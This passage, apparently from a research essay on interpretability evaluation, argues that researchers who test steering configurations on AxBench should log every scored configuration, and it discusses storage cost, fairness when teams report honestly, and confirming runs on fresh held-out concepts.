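These entries would let another team repeat the evaluation, and the stability figures show which choices can change the result. But a researcher could complete the checklist truthfully for her published configuration without mentioning 23 others that she tried and dropped. The checklist would be much more useful for estimating her effective number of tries if it included the number of scored configurations and a link to the scores on individual items. It also has no entry for the layer or for the model that scores the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues kept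 both fixed and name them as possible further sources of instability.

### Does this get in the way of exploration?

With a log, researchers can still explore freely, trying whatever they like in any order and for any reason, as long as they keep the results. They need fresh items only for the final run that confirms the chosen configuration. A strict limit on queries, or a server that hides failed scores, would make exploration harder. Many good ideas, including the output-score filter for SAE steering, came from looking closely at disappointing results, which such restrictions would have impeded.

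Logging takes some effort for choices that people make by eye, because someone has to write them down. For scored runs, the evaluation script can save the settings and scores automatically. Scores for all 2,800 queries in the central AxBench estimate would come to 1.4 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. If a researcher explores 24 steering configurations at full size and then tests the winner on 500 fresh concepts, this confirming run adds only about 4% to the number of responses.

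A more serious difficulty is that honest logs can put a team at a disadvantage. A team that reports 300 tries would face a larger deduction than a rival that made as many but reported five, and readers can't check a log that a team keeps for itself. The confirming run avoids this problem if someone else holds the fresh items and scores only one submission. This is feasible for AxBench, which already has unused concepts, but a metric such as spurious correlation removal has only two datasets, so someone would first have to build new ones.
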